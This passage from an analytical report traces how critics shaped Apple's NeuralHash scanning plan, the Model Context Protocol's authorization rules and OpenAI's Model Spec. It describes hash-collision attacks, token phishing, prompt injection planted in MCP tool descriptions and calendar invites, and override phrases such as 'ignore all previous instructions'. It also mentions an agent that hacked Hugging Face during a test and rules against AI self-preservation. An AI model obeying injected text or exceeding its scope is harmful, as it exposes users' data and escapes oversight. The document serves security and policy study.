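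They acknowledge that a threshold and human review can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged, and that celebrity portraits may not resemble the images on real lists. But they found that NeuralHash gave different codes to nearly two-thirds of the portraits that should have matched, so a system that required identical codes would have missed many of the images it was meant to detect.

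### Matches made on purpose

An error rate covers only accidental matches, but someone who can deliberately make one innocent picture match the list can make 30. On 18 August 2021 a developer posted a working copy of NeuralHash that he had rebuilt from code already on iPhones, and another user soon produced two unrelated images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Struppek and colleagues later tested NeuralHash systematically and found that they could force false matches and prevent true ones. They concluded that the technology was not ready for scanning on people's own devices.

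Apple replied that the version people had tested was not the one it would use for detection. A better answer was in the design, which had Apple's servers check each flagged picture with a second, independent code before an employee saw it and judged whether it showed abuse. These checks would make it hard to get someone reported with doctored holiday photos. They would not stop people from flooding the reviewers with false alarms, or protect someone who had been sent real abuse images, and people already send journalists such images to harass them.

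Apple described the second check in the paper of 13 August, five days before the first published false match, so the published tests do not seem to be the reason for it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives a different order, saying that Apple announced it would use additional codes after researchers had found the attacks. Criticism may still have played a part, since security researchers had warned of false matches in general terms before anyone produced one, or Apple may have thought of the check on its own.

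### A different list

The objection Apple found hardest to answer was that the system could be misused even if it made no errors. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explained on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that the items on the list are "just images" to the system, so anyone who controlled the list could use it to find everybody with a copy of a particular digital artwork. 9to5Mac (2021) gave a more worrying example, a photograph censored in China of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square. Silicon Republic quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that even a carefully thought-out and narrow "backdoor is still a backdoor".

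Two of the critics, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, had built a similar matching system for encrypted messages. They warned in the *Washington Post* that August that an operator could swap in any list without users noticing. By the end of the month, the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America and more than 90 other organisations had urged Apple to drop the plan. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) sets out the institute's technical concerns.

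Apple's reply changed within days. In the first version of its FAQ, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021), Apple only promised to refuse any government that asked it to add other images. The revised version, *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), added that "our system has been designed to prevent that from happening". The image list would contain only images that at least two child safety organisations, working under different governments, had submitted independently.

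Apple went further in the August threat paper, saying that every iPhone would carry the same list and that it would publish a fingerprint of the list for users to compare with the one on their phones. Outside auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing. If someone still got a political photograph onto the list, Apple's reviewers would see that it wasn't an abuse image and would not report the account.

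The two-government rule is a traceable change, though Apple did not credit it to any particular critic. Apple's first technical summary mentioned only lists from the Center "and other child safety organizations". However, Apple may have planned the rule from the start and left it out of a summary for general readers. In that case, the critics got Apple to explain its design, not change it.

Abelson and colleagues examined these safeguards in October 2021. The group of 14 included Whitfield Diffie and Matt Blaze, who had also criticised earlier government encryption plans. The group replied that two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same images, and that Apple could drop the rule or lower the threshold if a state pressed it hard enough. They pointed out that Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned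 company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Only a few organisations may legally look at the images, so an auditor would have to trust their account of what the list contained.

Apple was right that secretly adding a few codes to the list would not be enough to get innocent people reported. But a government with power over Apple's business would not need secrecy. It could order Apple to change the list, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions together, and cryptography cannot prevent a company from changing its software later. The design therefore depended on Apple's promise to refuse such orders, much as it had in the first version of the answers.

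This doesn't settle whether the system was worth having. The critics described a future danger, while abuse images were already circulating, and Apple's design would have exposed much less of customers' libraries to Apple than ordinary server scanning does. But the system checked only photos, and Abelson and colleagues observe that most abuse material had been video for some years. Anyone could also avoid the system by switching off iCloud Photos, although it might still have caught many people who didn't bother to.

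### The delay and the cancellation

On 3 September 2021 Apple postponed the launch, saying that it had received feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others, and would take more time over the coming months to collect input and improve the features. The link between the feedback and the delay is therefore only Apple's claim. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for delaying after attacks on NeuralHash were published, but the delay also followed the civil society campaign and complaints from Apple's own employees, which ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* mentions. *Bugs in our Pockets* came out six weeks after the postponement, so it could not have influenced it.

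Apple probably would not have postponed the system without the criticism. It spent August defending the design in a series of documents, then postponed it within a month of the announcement. Nobody outside Apple can say whether the technical objections mattered more than the bad publicity.

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, telling *Wired* that it had consulted experts and would put more effort into a separate feature that warns children about nude pictures in messages. It gave fuller reasons in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that was pressing it to detect abuse images in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's privately stored data would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

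Two years earlier, Apple had told the public that its design prevented this kind of expansion. Now it used its critics' argument against a group that wanted the scanning. This reversal is better evidence that the critics influenced Apple than the timing is. Still, the letter came eight months after the decision, and Apple may have picked the reasons that were easiest to defend. It also had a commercial reason to avoid the subject, since it announced stronger encryption for photos and other iCloud data on the day it cancelled the plan.

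Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash was still on Apple's devices after the company abandoned the plan, and that Macs have had what appears to be a new version since early 2024. Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

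## How did security reviewers change the Model Context Protocol?

In the spring of 2025, a group of engineers who specialise in logins and permissions reworked the access rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which affect which AI applications can reach someone's email, files or payment accounts. They did this by proposing replacement wording, an option open to critics of MCP that critics of Apple's photo-scanning design did not have. Much of the argument took place in public, so outsiders can follow several changes from the first objection to the final rule.

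### How an AI application reaches a tool

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. Under the protocol, a client inside an AI application exchanges messages with one or more servers. Each server offers tools, which are functions the AI model can call, for example to search a calendar or delete a file. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of accepted inputs. The model reads the description when deciding whether to use the tool.

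A tool server may run on the user's computer or on the internet. The first version of the protocol did not require authentication for remote servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the protocol's origins as a tool for local use. A server on the user's computer already runs with the user's permissions, but a remote server must determine whose data it may release and to which program.

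Many online services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give one program access to part of an account on another service. If someone wants an AI assistant to read her calendar, the assistant is the "client", the program that wants access, and the calendar service is the "resource server", which holds the data. An authorization server logs her in, asks for her consent and issues an access token, a string of characters that the client sends to the resource server with every request. MCP uses bearer tokens, which anyone who obtains them can generally use.

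### Objections to the March 2025 rules

The Model Context Protocol project added OAuth rules for remote servers on 26 March 2025. A client had to look for a file describing the authorization server at the root of the tool server's domain. If it found no file, it had to try standard login and token addresses on the same domain. A note said the authorization server could be a separate service, but the client still had to start its search at the tool server's domain. A tool server that relied on someone else's login service had to get a token from that service and then issue a second token of its own.

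Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization spec, a developer who wanted to let AI applications search a ticket database might also have to take on the difficult security work of running the software that logs people in and issues tokens. Den Delimarsky ran into this problem when he tried to connect prototypes to existing login services such as GitHub's. He argued in *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, that most developers are not security experts and should not need to be.

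Eight days after the rules came out, Aaron Parecki argued in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (2025) that they could be fixed with very little change. Parecki directs identity standards at Okta, which provides login services, and edits documents for the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force. He pointed out that OAuth had allowed separate authorization and resource servers for over a decade. He thought MCP developers had to combine them mainly because of the rule about where clients should look.

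Parecki liked the aim of that rule, which was to let a client start with only the tool server's address. He proposed achieving it with a different standard, Protected Resource Metadata. The client would ask the tool server for a short file naming its authorization server, then go to that server to log the user in. The tool server would only have to check tokens. He added that a token for the tool server should not also work on the company's ordinary programming interface, because then a leak from one would expose the other.

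Okta stood to gain from rules that made outside login services easy to use, and Parecki had helped persuade the working group to take up the metadata standard. But the change would also help any company that already ran its own authorization server, and anyone could verify, without trusting Okta, that the discovery rule encouraged combining the two roles.

### From blog post to specification

On 7 April, Delimarsky opened the pull request *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* under his GitHub name, localden (2025). He listed 17 contributors and 13 reviewers, including Parecki in both groups, and elsewhere described the work as a coordinated effort with Microsoft's developer and security divisions. Someone had already requested on the project's issue tracker that the tool server be treated as a resource server, so Parecki may not have been the first to ask for it.

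Delimarsky proposed that tool servers should rely on outside login services by default. If a request arrived without a token, the tool server would return an error message that included where to log in. He listed the metadata file as an open question, crediting Parecki with the suggestion and noting that the standard was still a draft. A reviewer who had already built something with the draft replied that it would let developers reuse tools made for OAuth. The draft became an official standard, RFC 9728, on 23 April, and before the end of the month reviewers discussing the proposal assumed that it used the file.

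The new version came out on 18 June, twelve weeks after the one it replaced. It classified tool servers as resource servers and required the metadata file. According to the Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog, the change came through a pull request other than Delimarsky's. The changelog gives that pull request's number but no reasons or names. The project closed Delimarsky's pull request after 112 commits (saved sets of edits).

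Parecki nevertheless comes close to being credited with this change. A proposal in the project's repository credits him with the metadata idea, and the published rule uses the same mechanism for the same purpose. He later added a note to his article saying that the June version had incorporated the article's changes. In a post on release day, Parecki (2025) thanked nine other people for the discussions and apologised to anyone he had left out, because the threads were "extremely long". He clearly influenced the design, but the record does not show how much of it would have happened without him.

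### Naming the token's recipient

Separating the two roles drew attention to another danger, which is that a dishonest tool server could send clients to somebody else's authorization server. In the discussion, Delimarsky described a scenario, which he credited to another contributor, where a user adds an unofficial Spotify tool server run by a criminal. The server tells the client to log in at Google and request permission to read files in Google Drive. The client gets the token from Google and sends it to the criminal.

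The proposal therefore required the client to tell the authorization server which tool server the token was for, using the Resource Indicators standard (RFC 8707). Nate Barbettini, one of the reviewers, asked whether this had to be mandatory, because OAuth made it optional and many authorization servers ignored it. He suggested clients could instead show the user which tool server was asking to log in, and where. Delimarsky thought that would be reasonably easy to build.

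On 29 April someone who ran both a tool server and an authorization server warned that phishers could imitate their tool server, trick customers into adding the imitation, and then use the customers' tokens at the real one. The commenter wanted the requirement to stay mandatory. Karl McGuinness, another reviewer, replied that he could accept it, but that an authorization server might silently ignore the extra information. He thought the project would also have to make authorization servers reject recipients they did not recognise. Alternatively, clients could by default accept only an authorization server at the same web origin as the tool server. Another commenter objected that this default would shut out tool servers that relied on outside login services, an arrangement the proposal was meant to encourage.

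The June version made the requirement mandatory for clients, according to the changelog, "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". This closely matches the warning in the phishing report of 29 April, but the report did not create the rule, since Barbettini was already questioning the requirement on 7 April, the day the proposal opened. The report may have helped the contested rule survive.

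### A token request before and after

Suppose a company called Ledger stores its customers' invoices. Its real tool server is at ledger.example, and it runs its own authorization server. A customer follows a link in a fake email and adds a thief's tool server, ledger-tools.example, to her AI application. The thief's server directs the application to Ledger's real login page, where the customer logs in and agrees. Ledger's authorization server returns a one-time code, which the application exchanges for a token by sending something like this:

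```
grant_type=authorization_code
code=7Qx2mB
client_id=assistant-app
code_verifier=m4KpT9
```

Ledger's security staff would see nothing wrong with this request. The customer and the code are real. The verifier, a secret that proves the program redeeming the code is the one that requested it, is correct because a legitimate application is making the request. The request doesn't show where the token will go next. The authorization server issues the token, the application sends it to ledger-tools.example, and the thief uses it at ledger.example to download the invoices.

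Since June 2025, the application has had to add one more line, both here and in the earlier request that opens the login page:

```
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fledger-tools.example
```

The percent codes stand for a colon and two slashes. Ledger's authorization server can now compare this address with a list of the company's own tool servers, find that it is missing, and refuse the request before the customer sees a consent page. The thief can't avoid this by claiming to be ledger.example in the metadata file, because the client must discard the file if the address in it differs from the one the client contacted.

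A second check covers the case where an authorization server serves many organisations and still issues a token for the thief's server, ledger-tools.example. The token names that server as its intended recipient, so ledger.example must reject it when the thief presents it there.

McGuinness's objection still holds. If Ledger's authorization server ignores the extra line, it will issue the same token as before, and the attack will work. In the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 text, the maintainers acknowledged that the protection works only when the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the line anyway, so that support can spread. The change still helps defenders because a company worried about imitations can fix its own authorization server and expect any client that follows the rules to send the information it needs.

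### Registration and mix-ups

An authorization server must also identify the program requesting access. Developers usually register their program with each service in advance, but this is impractical when thousands of AI applications might connect to thousands of tool servers. The March 2025 text recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program registers itself the first time it connects.

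Parecki had warned about this in his April article. The registration address has to be open to everyone, so anybody can create an entry without leaving a record of who developed the program. He expected most commercial services not to allow this on their main interfaces. He described an alternative that the social network Bluesky used. A program identifies itself with a web address, where its developer publishes the program's name and the addresses to which an authorization server may send codes. Parecki was drafting a standard for this approach, the Client ID Metadata Document, and said MCP's contributors were already discussing it.

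The November 2025 version made these documents the preferred method for programs and servers with no existing relationship, and kept automatic registration mainly for compatibility. This change can be traced to Parecki's article, which had used the same distinctive name almost eight months earlier, though others in the project may have pressed for it too. The November text also warns of a risk in this method, because the authorization server has to fetch an address that a stranger supplies, and that address might be a private one inside the company's network.

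In April, one reviewer wanted clients to find authorization servers through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, but another contributor replied that it wasn't relevant to the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists support for OpenID Connect discovery as the first major change in the November version.

The next version was the largest revision since the launch. The maintainers froze its text on 21 May 2026 and published it on 28 July, so developers had about ten weeks to try it on real workloads and report problems. Six proposals tightened authorization, according to the Model Context Protocol's post on the 2026 release candidate. One addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker tricks a client that uses several authorization servers into sending one server's authorization code to another. MCP clients are particularly exposed because one client often connects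 to many servers.

Before opening a login page, a client must now record which authorization server it has chosen. It then compares that record with the server name in the response, and stops if they differ. Authorization servers are only encouraged to include their name, though. If a server omits its name and has not advertised that it sends one, the client continues. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version. As with token recipients, they have required clients to act first, probably because many authorization servers belong to companies that built them for other purposes and may be slow to change them.

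### Numbered proposals and present governance

Most changes in the Model Context Protocol's 2026 changelog are listed with the number of a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document numbered after the pull request that introduced it. SEP-2468, for example, is about mix-up attacks. Readers can use the number to go directly to the reasons for a change. In June 2025, those reasons were scattered through long threads.

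The 2026 version introduced a requirement to match proposals with conformance tests. Another new policy requires the maintainers to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it. They deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in the same release, so it should remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

In late 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, with the stated aim of vendor-neutral governance, according to the Model Context Protocol's blog index. Reyes, in *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, lists the lead maintainers in 2026 as David Soria Parra, who worked on the protocol at Anthropic, and Delimarsky, who opened the proposal to rewrite the March 2025 rules. Delimarsky's new role gives him strong influence over the protocol, but it also means that his later proposals no longer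 count as outside criticism.

### What authorization leaves open

Every version of the specification since March 2025 has described authorization as optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still labels it "OPTIONAL" and says that remote servers that support it "should" follow the rules. Someone can therefore run a tool server on the public internet with no access control and still comply with the specification.

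Leaving authorization optional can make sense for servers that offer public information and for local servers, which can take their credentials from the computer they run on. During the 2025 review, one participant also asked how a server could let people see a list of its tools without logging in. But the same wording also covers a company that forgets to protect its customer records. A rule that applied only to servers with private data would separate these cases, although a client couldn't easily check from outside which kind of server it had found.

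Authorization also doesn't protect against harmful instructions in the text that the AI model reads. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, explains that models treat tool descriptions and retrieved data as trusted context before deciding what to do. Suppose a user adds a recipe server and properly approves it, but the description of its search tool includes an instruction to read the user's latest emails first and put them in the search box. If the model follows the instruction, it uses a valid token for the email server to fetch the emails and a valid token for the recipe server to pass on their contents. Both servers can check the recipient of every token and find nothing wrong.

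An attacker can write instructions for the model in a calendar invitation, which even a legitimate calendar server will deliver as ordinary data. A server may also change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. The protocol lets servers label their own tools as read-only or destructive, which can help an application decide when to ask for confirmation, but a malicious server can label its tools falsely.

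The reviewers of 2025 were mostly identity experts, and they improved the part of the protocol they understood best. When one of them asked how a server should request extra permission during a tool call, Delimarsky said the question was outside the proposal's scope. The November 2025 version describes how a server can request more permission, but this mechanism still controls only which program may use a tool. It doesn't detect whether the model is acting on the user's wishes or on instructions written by someone else.

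### What deployed servers do

Developers built on the protocol while its rules were still changing. In April 2025, twelve days after the first OAuth rules appeared, Delimarsky warned that his proposal might break code already written to follow them. By its first anniversary that November, the protocol had become the "de-facto standard" for connecting models to outside information, according to its maintainers in Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it.

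Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote tool servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth. In a random sample of the servers without authentication, most seemed to be tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

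They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. In one type, the server let a stranger register a program under an address the stranger controlled. If a victim then approved the program, the stranger could receive the authorization code. These results support what Parecki had said about automatic registration, though the maintainers had already dropped it as their first choice six months before the study appeared.

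The 119 servers are not a representative sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers chose only servers that advertised automatic registration, so it is not surprising that registration problems were so common. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well have been better protected. The result shows that servers that appear to follow the specification often have serious security flaws, but it does not show what proportion of all servers have them.

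In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. He found that 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth, compared with the roughly 70% that Zhou and colleagues found. A server without OAuth may still be protected by a fixed key, so the share open to anyone could be lower. Padilla searched in different places, and servers that demand a login are harder to test, so his sample probably leans towards unprotected ones. He also reported 68 vulnerabilities, including ways to run unauthorised database queries, and counted 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the server's machine without access controls.

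Of the servers Padilla confirmed in his third round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later. Counting servers gives a short-lived experiment the same weight as a service with a million users, and neither study estimates how many people the unprotected servers put at risk.

The studies also contain little about the rule that caused the most argument in 2025. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine kinds of flaw, but failing to check who a token is meant for was not one of them, so a server that accepts tokens issued for somebody else could have passed all nine tests.

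## What has criticism changed in the rules for ChatGPT and Claude?

The rules for ChatGPT and Claude are company documents, so outsiders mostly have to compare versions and infer what caused each change. Changes to the Model Context Protocol are easier to trace because readers can often look up a numbered proposal and follow the argument behind it. The best-documented outside influence on OpenAI's Model Spec is a survey that OpenAI ran itself. Far fewer documented changes can be traced to independent critics, and there is even less evidence about what has influenced Claude's constitution.

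### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

OpenAI's models take instructions from several sources, and these can conflict. The Model Spec handles conflicts through a "chain of command", which gives every instruction an authority level that determines who may override it. The version of 27 October 2025 has five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age, using messages that users may never see. Instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, rank third, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines.

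The Model Spec also contains its own rules at the lower levels, which serve as defaults. A user or developer can override a user-level default only explicitly, but can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the request doesn't mention swearing.

To apply the chain, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as an algebra tutor that gives hints but never full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because developers outrank users. Arguments don't change the ranking either,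 so a user can't override a root rule by claiming that thousands of people will die if the model follows it.

The Model Spec gives text in web pages, files and tool results no authority by default, which addresses the malicious calendar invitation and the recipe server with hidden instructions. The October 2025 version loosened this default slightly. OpenAI explained that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

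The ranks matter to reviewers because OpenAI can change a rule's force by changing its rank, without editing its wording. A critic who reads only the wording could miss that any user can now waive a rule that nobody could waive before.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests whether they do. In March 2026 it published a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals. If training teaches a model something that contradicts the text, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the model or the text. A new sentence in the Model Spec may therefore come from a failed test rather than from criticism.

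### What changed from one version to the next

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had made "many changes" because of public feedback since the first release, but it gave no example. It listed public feedback as one of the usual reasons for an update, along with problems that its own staff notice, changes in its policies, and new products or abilities. Most of these reasons come from inside the company.

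The table grades the main safety-relevant changes after the first version of May 2024.

| Version | Change | Evidence of outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More critical feedback to users, and a section meant to cover every reason for refusing a request | Claimed |
| September 2025 | Root level placed above system level | No known link |
| September 2025 | Rules for agents, including control of side effects | No known link; OpenAI cites a new product |
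| September 2025 | Several improvements to the sections on truth-seeking and on limits | Credited to a survey |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model | No link in OpenAI's release notes |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | No link in OpenAI's release notes |
| August 2026 | Clearer rules for teenagers and for false premises | No link in OpenAI's release notes |
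| October 2026 | Guidance on supporting human oversight, and a lower rank for the side-effects rule | No known link |

In May 2024, one of OpenAI's defaults for its models was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to clarify a user's assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate, and described these as "requests we've heard and improved on". Some people evidently asked for a model that would disagree with them more, but others may have asked for the opposite.

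OpenAI gives public input the clearest credit in its notes on the September 2025 Model Spec, which attribute several improvements to its "collective alignment" work. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and reports that the company made changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on, so this differs from accepting a critic's objection.

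Mental health experts may have influenced the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. On 3 October, OpenAI updated its GPT-5 Instant model to recognise people in distress and said that mental health experts had guided the work. Just over three weeks later, it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a root-level section on protecting people's ties to the world outside the chat. The subjects are similar, so the same advice could well have shaped both updates, but no one is credited in the notes on the Model Spec.

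Some edits are unrelated to criticism. In August 2026, OpenAI removed guidance it had written for models that did not reason before answering. In March, it had given an example of such guidance, an instruction to show work on hard calculations. Earlier models needed that instruction, but newer ones learn the habit in training.

Critics such as the user on OpenAI's forum have also asked for more detail about who makes these decisions. In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that dozens of people had written text for the Model Spec. It did not say whom to contact about a particular rule or why it did not adopt a given suggestion.

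### One critic's suggestions

Zvi Mowshowitz published long reviews of the Model Spec in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so his reviews are a useful test case. If published critiques often changed the text, some of his points should appear in later versions.

Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, his 2024 review, that calling a behaviour a "default" implies that the model will depart from it if the situation calls for it, and ideally when a user asks. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec match this almost perfectly, since guidelines give way to the situation and user-level defaults give way to a request. The match reflects a shared opinion rather than his influence, because OpenAI had already written in May 2024 that its defaults left final control to developers and users, and Mowshowitz noted that the company agreed with him.

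Mowshowitz's 2025 review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, raised a concern that is more likely to have influenced the rules. The highest level of authority was then called "platform", and he warned that anyone who gained access to the platform-level rules, possibly including an AI, could take over the whole system and point it at any objective. Seven months later OpenAI renamed the level "root" and placed it above system messages, which had previously had the same authority. In one example in the October 2025 text, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse the forbidden request that follows.

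Under the written rules, someone who gains control of the system messages can no longer use them to switch off the root rules. This addresses only part of Mowshowitz's concern, because whoever writes the root rules and trains the model on them still has the power he described. The change is also weak evidence that he influenced OpenAI, since the two texts share no unusual wording and OpenAI said its purpose was to make clear which parts of the Model Spec no conversation can override.

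The September version also added a section called "No other objectives". It forbids the model to pursue its own survival, evade shutdown, or accumulate computing power, data or credentials for its own sake. The section addresses the possibility that an AI itself might take control. But many people who work on AI safety had been writing about that danger for years, so the idea need not have come from a blog.

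Mowshowitz also had long-term doubts about relying purely on rules and duties, although he accepted that the chain of command is practical for now. OpenAI seemed to move towards his view in October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* said the move echoed Anthropic's use of a written constitution.

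Mowshowitz (2026) himself saw no such move. In a review a few days later, he called the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He thought its values were still rules of action, and that the contrast with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue, had if anything widened. He also regretted that OpenAI had cut back "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which had been whole sections at user level. He would have promoted them.

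OpenAI had removed these along with most of its detailed advice on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the way a model answers should adapt to each person's language, culture and preferences. That is a good reason to drop advice about formatting, but a much weaker reason to drop a line about loving humanity, which Mowshowitz pointed out is not a matter of style.

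These are only a few points from two long essays, and OpenAI may have adopted others. The closest any of these points came to success is a change that addresses part of one concern, and many other people could have prompted that change.

Mowshowitz's 2026 review includes a suggestion that would be a cleaner test of whether criticism changes the rules. The old version of OpenAI's spec distinguished a model that pursues the wrong goal, such as deleting all of a user's files when she says "clean up my desktop", from a model that understands its task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The new version merges these into failures that originate with "GPT", its new name for the assistant. It also separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions given by users or developers. Mowshowitz likes the new distinction but wants to keep the old one as well,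 which would make four categories.

He has a point, because the two failures need different remedies. The model that deleted the files should have asked a question first, and the model that got the dose wrong should have checked its facts. If the next version has these four categories, his review will be a likely reason.

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model can see from an old order that she has a severe peanut allergy. The model is supposed to mention the allergy before it orders. Mowshowitz agrees with the lesson but finds the case odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with that allergy would ask for it. OpenAI has said that it wants examples from near the boundary between good and bad answers,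 so it should be able to use this criticism.

### The rule on side effects

In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents, which apply when a model does things such as sending emails, buying tickets or changing files. OpenAI linked the rules to the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research. Under one rule, the user and the model agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The scope has a time limit, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The model may not go beyond the scope even when doing so seems good for the user.

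A second rule, "Control and communicate side effects", governs what the model does inside that scope. It should do what the task requires and little else, and avoid nasty surprises, especially lasting ones. It should prefer steps it can undo on its own. Before an irreversible step, it should make a backup or try a dry run.

OpenAI's main example is a user who wants to unsubscribe from newsletters she doesn't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. The model should offer to show her the list first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. If it simply starts deleting, it breaks the rule.

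Some side effects are less visible. In another example, a user gives her income and social security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The model finds a web page that recommends checking by opening a URL that contains both numbers. Opening it would send the numbers to whoever runs the site, even though it looks like reading, so the model should find another source.

The side-effects rule was at root level in October 2025, but the version of 29 October 2026 made it a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz wrote that this change made him sad. He also reported an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes nothing in practice because users could already do this.

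Opus is mostly right when a user risks only her own property. The old rule applied "within the defined scope", and the user helped to define the scope. Suppose the woman with the crowded mailbox answers, "No list and no archive, just delete them." She has agreed to the deletion, so it is no longer a surprise. A strict reader of the 2025 text might still have wanted the model to make a backup, since a root rule outranks a user, but under the 2026 text she can tell it not to make one.

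The move matters more when people use OpenAI's model through a developer's app. Suppose a company builds a mailbox-cleaning app and instructs the model to delete old mail immediately, without showing anyone a list. A customer who can't see this instruction asks for the list. Developers can also override user-level principles, and their instructions outrank a user's, so the model can follow the company's instruction and delete the mail.

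The 2025 text didn't settle this case. A careful reader could conclude that the developer had no power to remove a root-level precaution, or that the developer had only set the scope through the product's design, which the text allowed. Lowering the rule's rank makes the second reading much easier to defend. The customer has therefore lost a precaution that the company couldn't clearly take away before. She still has some protection, because the model must consider the purpose of its instructions, and no sensible company wants to destroy mail that its customers need.

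Other people can lose out too. The 2025 rule told the model to choose methods that cause little disruption to non-users as well as to the user. If someone asks an agent to reorganise a folder she shares with ten colleagues and to skip the backup, she accepts a risk for them too. Root rules against serious harm and illegal acts usually won't protect the colleagues, since losing a month of their work is neither. The argument for keeping the side-effects rule at root level is strongest here, because the person who waives the precaution may not be the one who loses work.

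A user can also waive a precaution in a careless moment. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, published by Clubic, describes an example from the new text in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he confirms. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make the override very inconvenient. This would also be useful for side effects, since someone who has told an agent always to make a backup may not want a hurried message to cancel that instruction.

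The changelog line that Mowshowitz quotes records the move but gives no reason for it. Infobae says the move came with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. OpenAI's earlier writing suggests why the rule fit poorly at root level. Most root rules are prohibitions, but in March 2026 OpenAI described this one as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well.

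The rule could hardly have been absolute, since the 2025 text counted even generating text as a side effect because it takes the user's time and money. The same text required the model to do nothing if two root rules conflicted. Doing nothing is safe in a conversation but may not be when an agent has already moved half of somebody's files. OpenAI may have had these problems in mind, or may have heard from users tired of agents asking for permission.

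The timing of the move will worry some people. CNA noted that the update followed scrutiny of OpenAI over an autonomous agent that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. But OpenAI kept one part of the rule at root level. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test.

The October 2025 version already contained nearly the same sentence, so the Hugging Face incident can't have prompted it, even though the sentence seems written for that case. The incident could be why OpenAI left this part in place when it moved the rest. Mowshowitz thought the wording was too narrow, because a model should treat all the effects of its actions as real, including intended ones.

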